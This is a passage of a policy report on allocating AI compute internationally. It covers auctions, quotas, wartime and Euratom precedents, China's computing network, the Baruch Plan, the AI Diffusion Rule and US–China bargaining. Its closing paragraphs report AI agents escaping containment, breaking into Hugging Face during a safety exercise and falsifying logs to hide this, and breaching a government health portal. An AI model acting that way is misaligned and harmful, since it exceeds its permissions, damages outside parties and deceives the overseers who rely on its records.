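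Researchers without much money do badly under this system. Congress approved $30 million for the National AI Research Resource in fiscal year 2026, while the largest cloud companies planned to invest about $690 billion. CNAS wants Congress to increase the funding. A central authority could instead reserve a share of the chips for science. One per cent of the world's 32 million H100-equivalents would be 320,000, slightly more than the largest data centre had in June 2025.

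The shortage may not last. TSMC's chief executive expects supply to catch up with demand in 2027, though the head of the memory maker SK Hynix thinks the memory shortage could continue until 2030.

### What an agreed policy would have to settle

Before an authority could allocate compute under an agreed policy, its members would need to agree on at least seven things:

- The total supply. Members might let factories make as many chips as they can sell, or set a limit and decide who can change it.
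- Shares between countries. A formula based on population would give the United States about 1.3 million of the 32 million H100-equivalents. One based on economic output would give it about 8 million, and one based on where the chips are now would give it about 23 million.
- Shares between training, inference and science. More training compute brings better models sooner, and more inference compute lets more people use the models that exist.
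- Military use. If armies are exempt, a government can call any project military. If they are not, the authority must learn each army's plans and decide whether it should have more compute than its enemy.
- Urgent requests. Hospitals might need a lot of compute at once in an epidemic. Chips held back for emergencies would sit idle in normal times, unless the authority lent them out for work that can stop at short notice.
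- Appeals. A company that wins its appeal after a year may find that its product is already obsolete.
- Revision. Users need stable allocations because a large training run takes months, but a quota fixed in numbers of chips would soon be out of date when the world's stock grows 2.6-fold a year.

The policy could fix the shares of compute or only the procedure for choosing them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) takes a similar distinction from the economist Friedrich Hayek, between rules that serve a particular goal and rules that set up a process. A rule giving science 20 per cent of all compute would serve a goal, while a rule on who sets science's share each year and how a laboratory can object would set up a process.

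Fixed shares go out of date quickly. Reasoning models, for example, shifted some computing from training to inference, so a split between the two that seemed right in 2023 would probably have been wrong by 2025. A procedure for revising the shares lasts longer, but governments that could not agree on military compute when they founded the authority would have the same dispute at every annual meeting.

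National shares of compute would probably be the hardest to negotiate, because they affect the balance of power. Once members had agreed on them, the authority could give each government its quota and let that government choose the users. This would spare the authority millions of decisions, but it would also let each government deny compute to its critics.

### The information problem

Hayek made the classic argument against central allocation in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people, and that much of it never reaches a planner. In his example, if a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises, and people all over the world use less of it without needing to know why.

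Compute works the same way. An engineer at a hospital may know that its scan-reading software would run on older chips and that half of its overnight jobs could wait until the weekend. An official on another continent does not know this, and the engineer might never think to put it on an application form. But if the price of compute doubled, she would have a good reason to switch to older chips and delay those jobs.

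Applicants also have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose an authority has ten blocks of chips to divide between two users. A's first block is worth 20 to it, the next 18, then 16, and so on down to 2. B's are worth 10, 9, 8, and so on down to 1. The best split gives A seven blocks and B three:

(20 + 18 + 16 + 14 + 12 + 10 + 8) + (10 + 9 + 8) = 98 + 27 = 125.

An eighth block would be worth only 6 to A, less than the 8 that B would lose by giving up its third.

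Now suppose B triples its claims, to 30, 27, 24 and so on, and the authority believes them. B gets six blocks and A gets four. A's blocks are really worth 68 to it and B's are worth 45, so the total falls to 113. B gains 18 and A loses 30.

| How the authority divides the blocks | A gets | B gets | True total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| It knows the true values | 7 | 3 | 125 |
| It believes B's tripled claims | 4 | 6 | 113 |
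| Both users triple their claims | 7 | 3 | 125 |
| It ignores all claims and splits the blocks equally | 5 | 5 | 120 |

In this example, an equal split does better than trusting the applicants, although it uses no information about them. The table also shows that exaggeration does no harm if everyone exaggerates by the same factor. But an honest applicant would then lose out, so each has a reason to claim a little more than the others.

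After the pandemic, according to CNAS, chip buyers ordered the same chips twice to make sure of getting enough, and manufacturers who expanded to meet the orders ended up with too much capacity and large losses. TSMC's chief executive has said that he is "very nervous" about whether today's AI demand is real. His customers expect to pay for what they order, so applicants to an authority that gave compute away would have even less reason to limit their requests.

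The authority could check some claims afterwards, because data centres record how busy their chips are. A company that had asked for too many chips would have idle ones, but it could keep them busy with work of little value, which would look the same in the records as useful work. AI could help officials read millions of applications, but it could not supply facts that applicants had left out or give them a reason to be honest.

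The best reply to Hayek is that large companies already plan the use of compute internally. At the end of 2025 Google's managers were dividing roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute among its products, researchers and cloud customers. If they can handle that much, central allocation is possible on a very large scale. But Google's managers can compare each internal use with what an outside customer would pay for the same chips. A world authority that abolished the market would have no such prices to guide it.

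### Auctions and tradable quotas

An authority could still use prices by auctioning its compute. Suppose A and B bid for each block, the ten highest bids win, and every winner pays the highest losing bid. If both bid honestly, A gets seven blocks, B gets three, and the price is 7, so B pays 21 for blocks worth 27. If B triples its bids, it wins six blocks but raises the price to 12, so it loses money by exaggerating, paying 72 for blocks worth 45.

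Auctions work less well when a few buyers are very large. A could bid for only five blocks, which would bring the price down to 5. It would then pay 25 for blocks worth 80 and gain 55, compared with 49 from honest bidding. B would get the other five blocks, and the total value would fall to 120. Since five companies own most of the world's AI compute, an authority would have to watch for large buyers bidding for less than they want. More complicated auctions can remove the incentive to do this, but officials would find them harder to explain to the losers.

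Tradable quotas begin with a fixed share for each user. If A and B start with five blocks each, A will buy two from B, because they are worth 10 and 8 to A but only 6 and 7 to B. That brings the total back to 125. The authority does not need to know these values, as long as it sets the quotas by something applicants cannot easily exaggerate, such as population. If it based them on B's false claims, trading would still produce the best split, but A would have to buy back three blocks that B got by lying.

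Both methods measure value by what people will pay, which is unfair to the poor. Suppose B is the health ministry of a poor country, and each block is worth three times as much to its patients as the ministry can afford to pay. With the benefit to patients included, the best split gives B six blocks and is worth 203, while an auction gives it three and is worth 179. B's tripled claims would be true in this case, but an official who sees only the claims cannot tell the ministry from a company that is lying.

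Quotas would help the ministry more than an auction would. With five blocks each, the total is 200, and a ministry that cared about its patients would refuse A's offers. A country with more urgent needs than computing could sell its quota and spend the money on them. But a corrupt government could sell its quota and keep the money, and the compute would end up with the same rich companies as before. This would disappoint supporters of fair access who want poorer countries to use AI themselves.

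Prices don't measure danger, and the highest bidder may be planning the riskiest project. An authority could screen bidders for safety first and auction compute only to those that passed. It would also need to record every trade and limit how much any one company could hold. Officials would have far less discretion under this system than if they judged every project on its merits.

### The Controlled Materials Plan

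The US government allocated scarce materials across the whole economy during the Second World War. At first it gave military contracts priority ratings, and suppliers filled the highest-rated orders first. But the ratings did not limit how much metal anyone could claim, and officials gave top ratings to more orders than the mills could fill. In 1942 the government added higher ratings, but these soon lost much of their value too.

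The War Production Board announced its replacement, the Controlled Materials Plan, in November 1942, and it was in full operation by July 1943. It covered steel, copper and aluminium, and repeated the same steps every quarter:

1. A handful of "claimant agencies", including the Army, the Navy and an office for civilian needs, estimated how much of each metal their programmes required.
2. The Board compared the requests with the expected supply and gave each agency a share.
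3. The agencies divided their shares among their main contractors, who passed some on to their own suppliers.
4. Each order to a mill carried an allotment number, which worked rather like a cheque drawn on the agency's account.

An agency that wanted more tanks now had to take the steel from something else in its own programme. It could still exaggerate its needs to the Board, but it could no longer promise the same steel to more than one user.

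Historians generally credit the plan with matching war orders to the available metal. Its effect on production is less clear. Output had risen steeply before the plan began, and by 1943 workers and finished parts were often scarcer than metal. The Board's economists had also helped persuade the armed forces to cut their 1943 programme by more than a tenth, which made the remaining claims easier to meet. The government thought well enough of the plan to revive it for the Korean War.

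The plan is good evidence that one body can allocate a scarce input on a huge scale, at least for a few years. But all its claimants were on the same side in the war, and the president could settle a dispute between the Army and the Navy. A world authority would have to divide chips between governments that fear each other, with nobody above them to settle disputes. The Board dealt with a few agencies instead of judging every factory itself, and a world authority could do something similar by allocating compute to countries.

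Compute is easier to allocate than steel in one way. Once a shipyard has built steel into a hull, nobody else can use it, but a chip that runs a chatbot this quarter can be used by a hospital the next. Officials could therefore correct their mistakes by reassigning chips, although doing so halfway through a training run might waste months of work.

### The Euratom Supply Agency

The Euratom Supply Agency has much stronger legal powers than it normally uses. Under the 1957 treaty that founded the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), the agency has first claim on uranium and other nuclear fuel produced in member states. It also has the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts, whether the fuel comes from inside or outside the Community. The Community legally owns the enriched uranium and plutonium in civilian use, though the power companies that hold them are free to use them. The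 treaty does not cover military material.

The founders expected uranium to be scarce, but it was plentiful. A power company therefore chooses its own supplier, negotiates the price and quantity, and sends the contract to the agency for approval. During the 1960s France bypassed the agency, arguing that the supply rules had lapsed. The European Court of Justice ruled in 1971 that the rules were still in force, but the agency did not become a central buyer.

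The Euratom Supply Agency has sometimes used its power to restrict purchases. In the 1990s it limited imports of cheap uranium from the former Soviet Union so that Europe would not depend too heavily on one source. The operator of a German nuclear power station challenged this in court and lost.

Legally, this is the closest precedent for a world authority over compute, since several governments gave a common body control over a strategic material. But we can learn little from it about rationing, because the agency has hardly ever had to choose which power stations would get fuel. If chips became plentiful, an authority over compute might also end up mostly approving contracts, and it would then have almost no experience of using its extensive legal powers in a shortage.

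### China's national computing network

China is planning a network that could eventually allocate much of its compute. Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported in June 2026 that planners were drafting a programme to spend 2 trillion yuan, or about $295 billion, on connected data centres over five years. State-owned China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of them, and Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80 per cent of the technology, including the AI chips. The discussions were at an early stage, and it was unclear how the network would work with the data centres of private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent.

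Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that officials had already given the plan's 2 trillion yuan figure in January 2025. That comes to about $60 billion a year, compared with the $760 billion that the largest American cloud companies were expected to invest in 2026.

An earlier building programme with heavy state involvement had gone badly. Malay Mail (2025) carried a Reuters report that the industry ministry had licensed at least 7,000 computing centres, many with local government backing. Four sources estimated that about 20 to 30 per cent of the capacity was in use. Local governments and investors had expected the state to buy the computing power, so they often built without checking whether anyone else wanted it. Some centres in the far west were too slow for uses such as high-frequency trading, and the mixture of Nvidia and Chinese chips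 made the centres hard to combine. Developers and officials cancelled more than 100 projects in 18 months. The central planners then moved towards requiring new projects to have a customer and a minimum level of use.

The national network is partly meant to use this idle capacity. Xinhua's *“十五五”开局之年推进算力网建设观察* (2026) describes a data centre in Sichuan where staff match urgent training jobs with unused chips in other parts of the country. An executive at one of the network's main sites, in Zhengzhou, said better scheduling had raised use from less than half of capacity to all of it, though this is the company's own claim.

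So far, monitoring has advanced further than allocation. In July, Xinhua reported that a national platform for monitoring and scheduling had connected to about 70 per cent of China's AI computing, while the headline of People's Daily's *超六成算力纳入监测，一体化算力网如何建？* (2026) put the monitored share of computing at over 60 per cent. The two figures may count different kinds of computing. *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (林, 2026) reports that a platform under the industry ministry now covers all 31 provincial-level regions, up from 10 a year earlier, and that unified scheduling is among its next steps. The platform's marketplace has more than 10,000 business users and more than 200 suppliers, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026).

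Officials describe the system as a market, and in June the state planning agency promised that market forces would play a "decisive role" in it, according to China Daily's *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (2026). But the central government keeps expanding its own role. Global Times' *China unveils 2030 roadmap for next-generation networks* describes a November 2026 plan that includes a unified national platform to monitor and schedule computing.

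Better connections between sites would make pooling chips more useful. Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power* summarises an article by the network scientist Liu Yunjie, who cites tests in which training a model across sites 2,000 kilometres apart was 98 per cent as efficient as training it in one place. If that holds for the largest models, an allocator could combine spare chips from several provinces into one training run.

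The network differs from a world authority in most other ways. One government runs it, private companies still control their own large data centres, and its purpose is to get more computing done, whereas a world authority might often have to refuse requests for computing. Its history is useful mainly as a warning that a government can pay for a great deal of computing capacity and still put much of it where few people want it. But a government that can see most of its country's AI chips and send work to them could make its allocations compulsory with little new technology.

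### A compute reserve

A compute reserve, which would buy chips and then lease or resell them, would leave most allocation decisions to the market. If it worked like a central bank, which influences borrowing costs without choosing who gets a loan, it would decide how much compute was available and let users compete for it.

Slowing the growth of compute this way would be expensive. At 2.6-fold annual growth, the world's 32 million H100-equivalents would become about 83 million in a year. To hold the number in use to 64 million, a reserve would have to take 19 million off the market, more than a third of the new chips. At $10,000 each, a round figure chosen for illustration, they would cost $190 billion. Unlike a central bank, which can create the money it spends, a reserve would have to raise its money from governments.

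The chips would also lose value in storage. If buyers get 1.3 times as much compute for their money each year, the reserve's chips would lose nearly a quarter of their value in the first year, or about $44 billion. A shortage could reduce the loss or even turn it into a profit, as owners of H100s have found. Over time, though, the reserve's purchases would raise prices and encourage manufacturers to build more factories. The reserve would then have to buy even more chips, unless governments also limited production.

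A reserve could release its chips quickly only if it had somewhere to run them. At the New Carlisle data centre's ratio of power to computing, 19 million H100-equivalents would need about 30 gigawatts, and few governments would pay to keep that much capacity idle. Taking chips back would be even harder if the reserve had sold them. Short leases would solve that problem, because the reserve could reduce the supply by letting some leases expire. But if it could choose whose lease to renew, it would be allocating compute. It could avoid this by auctioning every lease under the same rules.

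Central banks can judge their policy by inflation figures, but nobody has a comparable measure of how much compute is safe. Better algorithms make the target harder to set. If methods became three times as efficient every year, the reserve would have to withdraw two-thirds of all working chips each year just to keep the world's effective computing power constant, and it would need to own nearly all the chips. A reserve is therefore much better suited to slowing AI somewhat than to stopping it.

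To prevent the concentration of power that BlueDot Impact warns of, the reserve's members would have to bar governments from using the 19 million spare chips for their own AI projects and let outsiders inspect the stockpile.

Poorer users would still lose most auctions. The reserve could spend part of its income on vouchers that let hospitals, universities and small countries bid alongside everyone else. Local governments in China already give small businesses computing vouchers. Officials would have to choose who received the vouchers, but applicants they turned down could still buy compute without the discount.

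## Whether governments would accept it

Every method of allocating compute, from quotas to a reserve, requires governments to give up control they would rather keep. The United States offered to give up control of atomic energy in 1946, but the talks failed within about two years. In 2025 it tried to ration AI chips around the world on its own authority, and the scheme lasted four months.

### The Baruch Plan

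In March 1946 President Truman asked Bernard Baruch, a financier, to turn *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* into a formal American proposal. Baruch kept its central idea, an international authority in charge of every dangerous stage of atomic energy, but he thought it needed penalties for violations. Acheson had left them out because he believed that no treaty could punish a great power without a war.

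Under Baruch's version, any country that broke the rules would face swift and certain punishment, which no permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto. Each of the five permanent members can normally block action, including action against itself, but Baruch argued that a country caught making bombs should not be able to do so.

He presented the plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the control system was working. Until then it would keep its bombs while other countries opened their uranium mines to the authority.

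Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Every country would sign a ban on atomic weapons and destroy its stock within three months, and talks about inspection would follow. Only the United States had any bombs, so it would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

The Soviet government had three main objections to the American plan:

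- The United States and its allies could outvote the Soviet Union in almost any UN body. The veto was its only protection, and Baruch wanted to remove it where the stakes were highest.
- Foreign managers would run mines and factories on Soviet territory, and inspectors would travel around a country that kept even ordinary economic figures secret.
- The American monopoly would continue until a body with an American majority decided that the controls were good enough.

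Neither government behaved as if it expected a deal. The United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, during the talks, and in August Congress made it illegal to share atomic secrets even with Britain. The Soviet Union was working on its own bomb, with help from spies at Los Alamos. Historians still disagree about whether the American offer was sincere. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had welcomed it, later complained that Congress had insisted on clauses it knew the Russians would refuse.

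At the end of December the Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without the Soviet Union. Talks continued into 1948, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

### What would be different for compute

The dispute over who goes first would almost certainly return. An authority over compute would have to begin by counting chips, so China would have to open its data centres and factories to inspectors while the United States still had about seven times as many chips. China could demand that the United States hand over some of its chips first, and the United States would reply that nobody could yet check what China was hiding. Small matching steps would help by limiting what each side risked at once, but even the first step would reveal the locations of each side's data centres to the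 other's military.

The veto would cause the same trouble, because strong countries will not join an authority they cannot block. The MIRI draft keeps the veto. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* would give off-switches to a minority of members. This might have suited the Soviet Union better than Baruch's plan did, because a country that expects to lose most votes has good reason to prefer an organisation it can stop.

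Other causes of the failure have weakened since 1946. Only the United States had the bomb then, whereas China already has good AI models and a chip industry. MIRI estimates the American lead at around six months, compared with four years between the first American and Soviet bomb tests. China therefore has more to offer in a bargain than the Soviet Union did, and less reason to think that an agreement would shut it out of the technology. Many researchers also think that an AI system, unlike an atomic bomb, could escape from the country that built it. If the two governments share that fear, each might want limits for its own protection as well as to restrain its rival.

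In one respect, governments would find AI chips harder to give up than nuclear plants in 1946. There was no nuclear power industry then, so the authority would mostly have taken over plants that governments owned. Private companies earn a lot of money from AI chips, and every government that hosts those companies would lose some tax revenue and economic growth by giving the chips up.

The Americans also misjudged how long they could control the supply of uranium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, tried to buy up the world's known uranium and thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb. Expecting ASML's monopoly on EUV machines to force China into an agreement is a similar bet, though a better one, because EUV machines, unlike uranium, will not turn up in many places.

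### The AI Diffusion Rule

The nearest thing to a legal scheme for allocating AI chips worldwide was the US Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The Biden administration published it in January 2025, in its last week in office, and gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it.

| Group | Examples | Limit on advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 18 close allies and partners | Britain, Germany, Japan, Taiwan | No national limit |
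| Most other countries | India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland, the Gulf states | About 50,000 H100s each from 2025 to 2027 |
| About two dozen countries under US arms embargoes | China, Russia, Iran | Almost none |

The rule measured the quotas in "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it counts for about 15,800. Each country in the middle group could import 790 million units over three years:

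790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s.

A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double its quota. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer did not count towards the quota, so a university could usually buy what it needed. A trusted company based in a middle-group country could qualify to buy the equivalent of up to about 320,000 H100s over two years.

Cloud companies based in the United States or a close ally could build data centres abroad without a licence for each one if they kept at least 75 per cent of their AI computing power in the top group of countries and put no more than 7 per cent in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. Two American officials could therefore have limited how much computing power Microsoft put in Brazil, but they could not have chosen who used it there.

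The rule therefore came close to a world authority that only sets national quotas. But the other countries had no vote on their quotas, and the United States set no quota for itself.

The rule quickly drew objections. It divided the European Union's single market by putting 10 member states in the top group and 17 in the middle group. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, protested that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Nvidia called the rule misguided. Microsoft accepted the need for security standards but warned that countries in the middle group would turn to Chinese suppliers.

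Many of those countries would never have needed 50,000 H100s by 2027, but they disliked being ranked below their neighbours. On 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, citing, among other reasons, the damage done by downgrading dozens of countries to "second-tier status". A world authority would also need to rank countries, or at least give them different quotas, and would have to justify each difference to the country that got less.

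One government could write a worldwide quota quickly because it did not need anyone else's agreement, but this also meant that the next government could cancel the quota with a press release.

### Chip exports since the quotas

Washington has since relied mainly on licences and deals with individual countries. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates reached a preliminary agreement that would reportedly let it import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, ten times the three-year quota it would have had under the Diffusion Rule. The Commerce Department drafted a replacement for the rule but withdrew the draft in March 2026.

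China still needs a licence for each purchase of advanced chips, but the terms have loosened. In December 2025 President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is better than the H20 but a generation behind Nvidia's best. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) collected alarmed reactions, including a warning from Rush Doshi, a former National Security Council official, that the exports could be "possibly decisive in the AI race". A rule published in January 2026 capped sales of each such chip to China at half the volume sold to American customers.

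AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* says Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s. An H200 performs about as many operations a second as an H100, so these orders would have increased China's AI computing power by roughly 70 per cent from ChinaTalk's estimate for the end of 2025. Few of the chips seem to have arrived, since sales had stalled by March. The article suggests that the United States should use exports to keep a fixed lead in computing power rather than the widest possible one. One way would be to match the quality of exported chips to that of China's own.

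This may be a sensible export policy because it reduces China's need for a separate supply, but it would have almost no chance as the basis of a treaty, since China would have to agree to stay behind.

### What governments say they want

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI. The UN had just created a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI governance. Both are only advisory, so the United States would presumably object even more strongly to a body with power over chips.

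President Trump has not softened this position, despite the alarming year that followed. At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. His administration now uses "super intelligence", or "SI", as a name for AI in general. He also called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that need watching.

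China speaks much more warmly about international bodies, but its support for world governance does not extend to central control of compute. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably with headquarters in Shanghai, to coordinate rules and help poorer countries build their AI. The proposal would give China a leading role in setting standards, but it included no power to inspect Chinese data centres or confiscate anyone's chips. China also objects to restricting technology on safety grounds and sees many American controls as attempts to preserve American dominance, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

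The European Union regulates AI more strictly than either, yet it wants more chips and fewer foreign restrictions on them. In August 2025 it said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips, and it plans several "gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. Those would make it less dependent on American cloud companies, but joining a world authority would make it dependent on another outside body.

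India has long refused treaties that divide countries into ranks. It never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows nuclear weapons only to countries that tested one before 1967. Its government now rents out about 38,000 GPUs, at most about 0.1 per cent of the world's AI compute, to researchers and start-ups at subsidised prices. India might welcome an authority that allocated compute by population, but it would probably oppose one that froze each country's current share.

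The Gulf states have money and cheap energy, and they have found they can get chips by bargaining directly with Washington. An authority with fixed rules would take that advantage away.

### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have at least started to talk about AI. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. In Washington in September, they agreed to hold the next exchange by November and to set up a separate channel for reporting AI incidents.

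ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence" and the Chinese wrote "AI". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, but the ministry did not adopt it. The difference is harmless here. However, a treaty on superintelligence in the usual sense would have to define the word, which would be harder if one party already used it for AI in general, including chatbots.

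The incident channel would let each government learn of an accident before mistaking it for an attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that the governments might use it if an AI agent broke into computers in either country. He says each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would have to agree on what counts as serious. Such reporting rules would also be useful for any later agreement on compute.

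In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share ways of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Xinhua gave a vaguer account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi said the countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

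VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included the understanding. President Biden and Xi had endorsed a similar principle for nuclear weapons in November 2024. The new understanding extends it to other major military actions, which nobody has defined. Bessent also said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. By late November, neither government had announced an agreement to count chips, admit inspectors or limit training.

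Experts without official roles have gone further, but they have not proposed shared control of compute. *Advancing human control of military AI*, published in September by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, contains proposals by Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. It came out of a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Sisson would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI to decide independently to use nuclear weapons. He also proposes a military hotline and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", without which each country could use the same words to justify a different amount of automation.

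Neither government has endorsed these ideas, which, as The Straits Times reports them, include no chip registry, inspectorate or off-switches. Even the hotline might go unanswered. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Chinese officials refused to answer calls from their American counterparts. Carla Freeman, a China specialist, explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have chosen a response, which may take days.

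In 2015, China and the United States promised not to hack each other's trade secrets with the intent of helping their own companies. ChinaTalk calls the promise short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. An agreement about chips would be easier to check, since inspectors can count hardware without knowing its intended use. But the count would also show each government how far ahead or behind it was, and neither has offered to do one.

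Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. But he thinks talking could build some confidence.

### Why the leader and the follower both refuse

McGuire's explanation is that the United States leads in AI, while China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why this makes a bargain difficult.

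Suppose that winning the race to superintelligence is worth 100 points, and that losing it is worth nothing. A disaster is also worth nothing to either country. An unregulated race has a 10 per cent chance of disaster, and an agreement would cut this to 5 per cent. If there is no disaster, the leader has a 70 per cent chance of winning. Racing is then worth

leader: 0.9 × 70 = 63 points

follower: 0.9 × 30 = 27 points.

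An agreement gives them 95 points to divide, so both would gain if the leader took 65 and the follower 30. The follower would welcome an equal split of 47.5 each, but the leader would rather race. It would accept an equal split only if it thought the chance of disaster in a race was above 32 per cent.

Now suppose the follower thinks it has a 40 per cent chance of winning, while the leader still puts its own chance at 70 per cent. The follower wants at least 36 points and the leader at least 63, a total of 99, but there are only 95 to divide. No agreement is possible, even though one would make both countries safer. Both would have to believe that a race had at least a roughly 14 per cent chance of disaster for any division to satisfy them.

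A shared fear of AI is therefore enough only if it outweighs both governments' optimism about winning, and the leader has to be even more afraid before it will accept equality. The calculation also makes the generous assumption that the parties can divide the benefits smoothly and trust each other to keep to the division.

The follower also worries that any division will become permanent. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that the Americans and Soviets had taken more than a decade to build towards nuclear coordination. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," the counterpart answered. One remark is weak evidence about Chinese policy, but a Chinese official would understandably be wary of a bargain modelled on the Cold War.

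Regular reviews of shares might reassure China because each one could further reduce the United States' lead, but they would worry the United States for the same reason. Forethought's idea of an arrangement that expires might also reassure China.

### The other countries

A world authority would also need the consent of countries that are not in the race. Many of them would gain or lose a lot depending on the formula for dividing compute. The table shows how two formulas would divide the current stock of about 32 million H100-equivalents, using rough shares of world population and economic output.

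| | Share by population | Share by economic output |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.3 million | 8 million |
| China | 5.5 million | 5.3 million |
| European Union | 1.8 million | 5.7 million |
| India | 5.7 million | 1.1 million |
| United Arab Emirates | 40,000 | 150,000 |

The United States would lose heavily whether shares were set by population or by output, since it now has about 23 million. China would gain either way, because even the higher estimates of its present stock are mostly below 5.3 million. India would get five times as much by population as by output, so it and the EU would probably oppose each other. The Emirates would do far better by keeping their present arrangement with Washington.

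Countries that make chips or chipmaking equipment would also lose influence over other governments, which the table doesn't show. The Netherlands has influence in Washington and Beijing because its government decides where ASML may send its machines. South Korea's memory makers give it a similar advantage. If an authority took over those decisions, each country would have one vote among many on a matter it now controls. They might agree in return for money or a permanent seat.

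Taiwan would be the hardest case. Many Taiwanese believe other countries would help defend the island partly because of TSMC, and an authority that controlled where TSMC's chips went might weaken that reason. China claims Taiwan as part of its territory and would object to it joining as a state. But an authority could hardly control the supply of AI chips without an arrangement with Taiwan's government, because factories there make most of them. The supervised plans avoid some of these problems by letting companies keep their chips, though inspectors would still have to work in Taiwan.

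### Trade pressure

If no division of the benefits satisfies both sides, one side can try to make refusal worse for the other. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (October 2026), Goldstein and Salib proposed doing this through trade. They accept that China will not agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, so they argue that the United States should be ready to threaten to restrict trade to get a deal that binds both countries.

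In the example above, trade losses worth 10 points would lower the least that China would accept from 36 points to 26, making an agreement possible. But the United States would still want at least 63 of the 95 points, so China could get at most 32, about a third. That would leave China in second place, which Goldstein and Salib say it will refuse if the arrangement is permanent. The threat of trade losses can therefore make a deal possible without making it equal, and the United States would still have to offer more than its bargaining position required.

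China can also retaliate. It dominates the processing of rare earths, metals that many electronics and weapons factories need, and in 2025 it restricted their export during a trade dispute with the United States. If the United States also lost 10 points through retaliation, it would settle for 53 and China could get up to 42. Harming each other would thus bring the two countries closer to a fair bargain.

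Washington has lately been trying to avoid such a fight. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argues that the United States loosened its chip controls because it feared trade disruption, and that this gave China access to chips it did not want. In September 2026 the two governments extended their trade truce by two months. Restricted trade would also hurt American companies. Lawfare reports that Chinese orders made up more than 20 per cent of sales at Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm in 2022.

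Trade pressure is probably better for starting negotiations than for sustaining an agreement. China would have to admit inspectors for years, and a government that had signed under a threat would look for a chance to leave once the threat became less credible. It would also have a strong reason to reduce its dependence on foreign trade, as it did with chips. A guaranteed supply of compute would give China something to lose by leaving, so combining it with a threat would work better than a threat alone.

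### What might change governments' minds

Many supporters of stronger control expect a serious accident to persuade governments, since argument has not. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that fatal military AI mistakes would keep happening "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". The Center for American Progress, by contrast, argued before the September summit that the two countries urgently needed to slow down because models had already escaped containment and hacked outsiders.

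The most serious of those incidents took place in July 2026, when nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they were doing. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data. Within months the United States and China had agreed to set up an incident channel. The two countries had already planned a dialogue in May, so the incidents do not fully explain the agreement, but they probably made the channel easier to justify. The incidents did not persuade Trump to accept international regulation.

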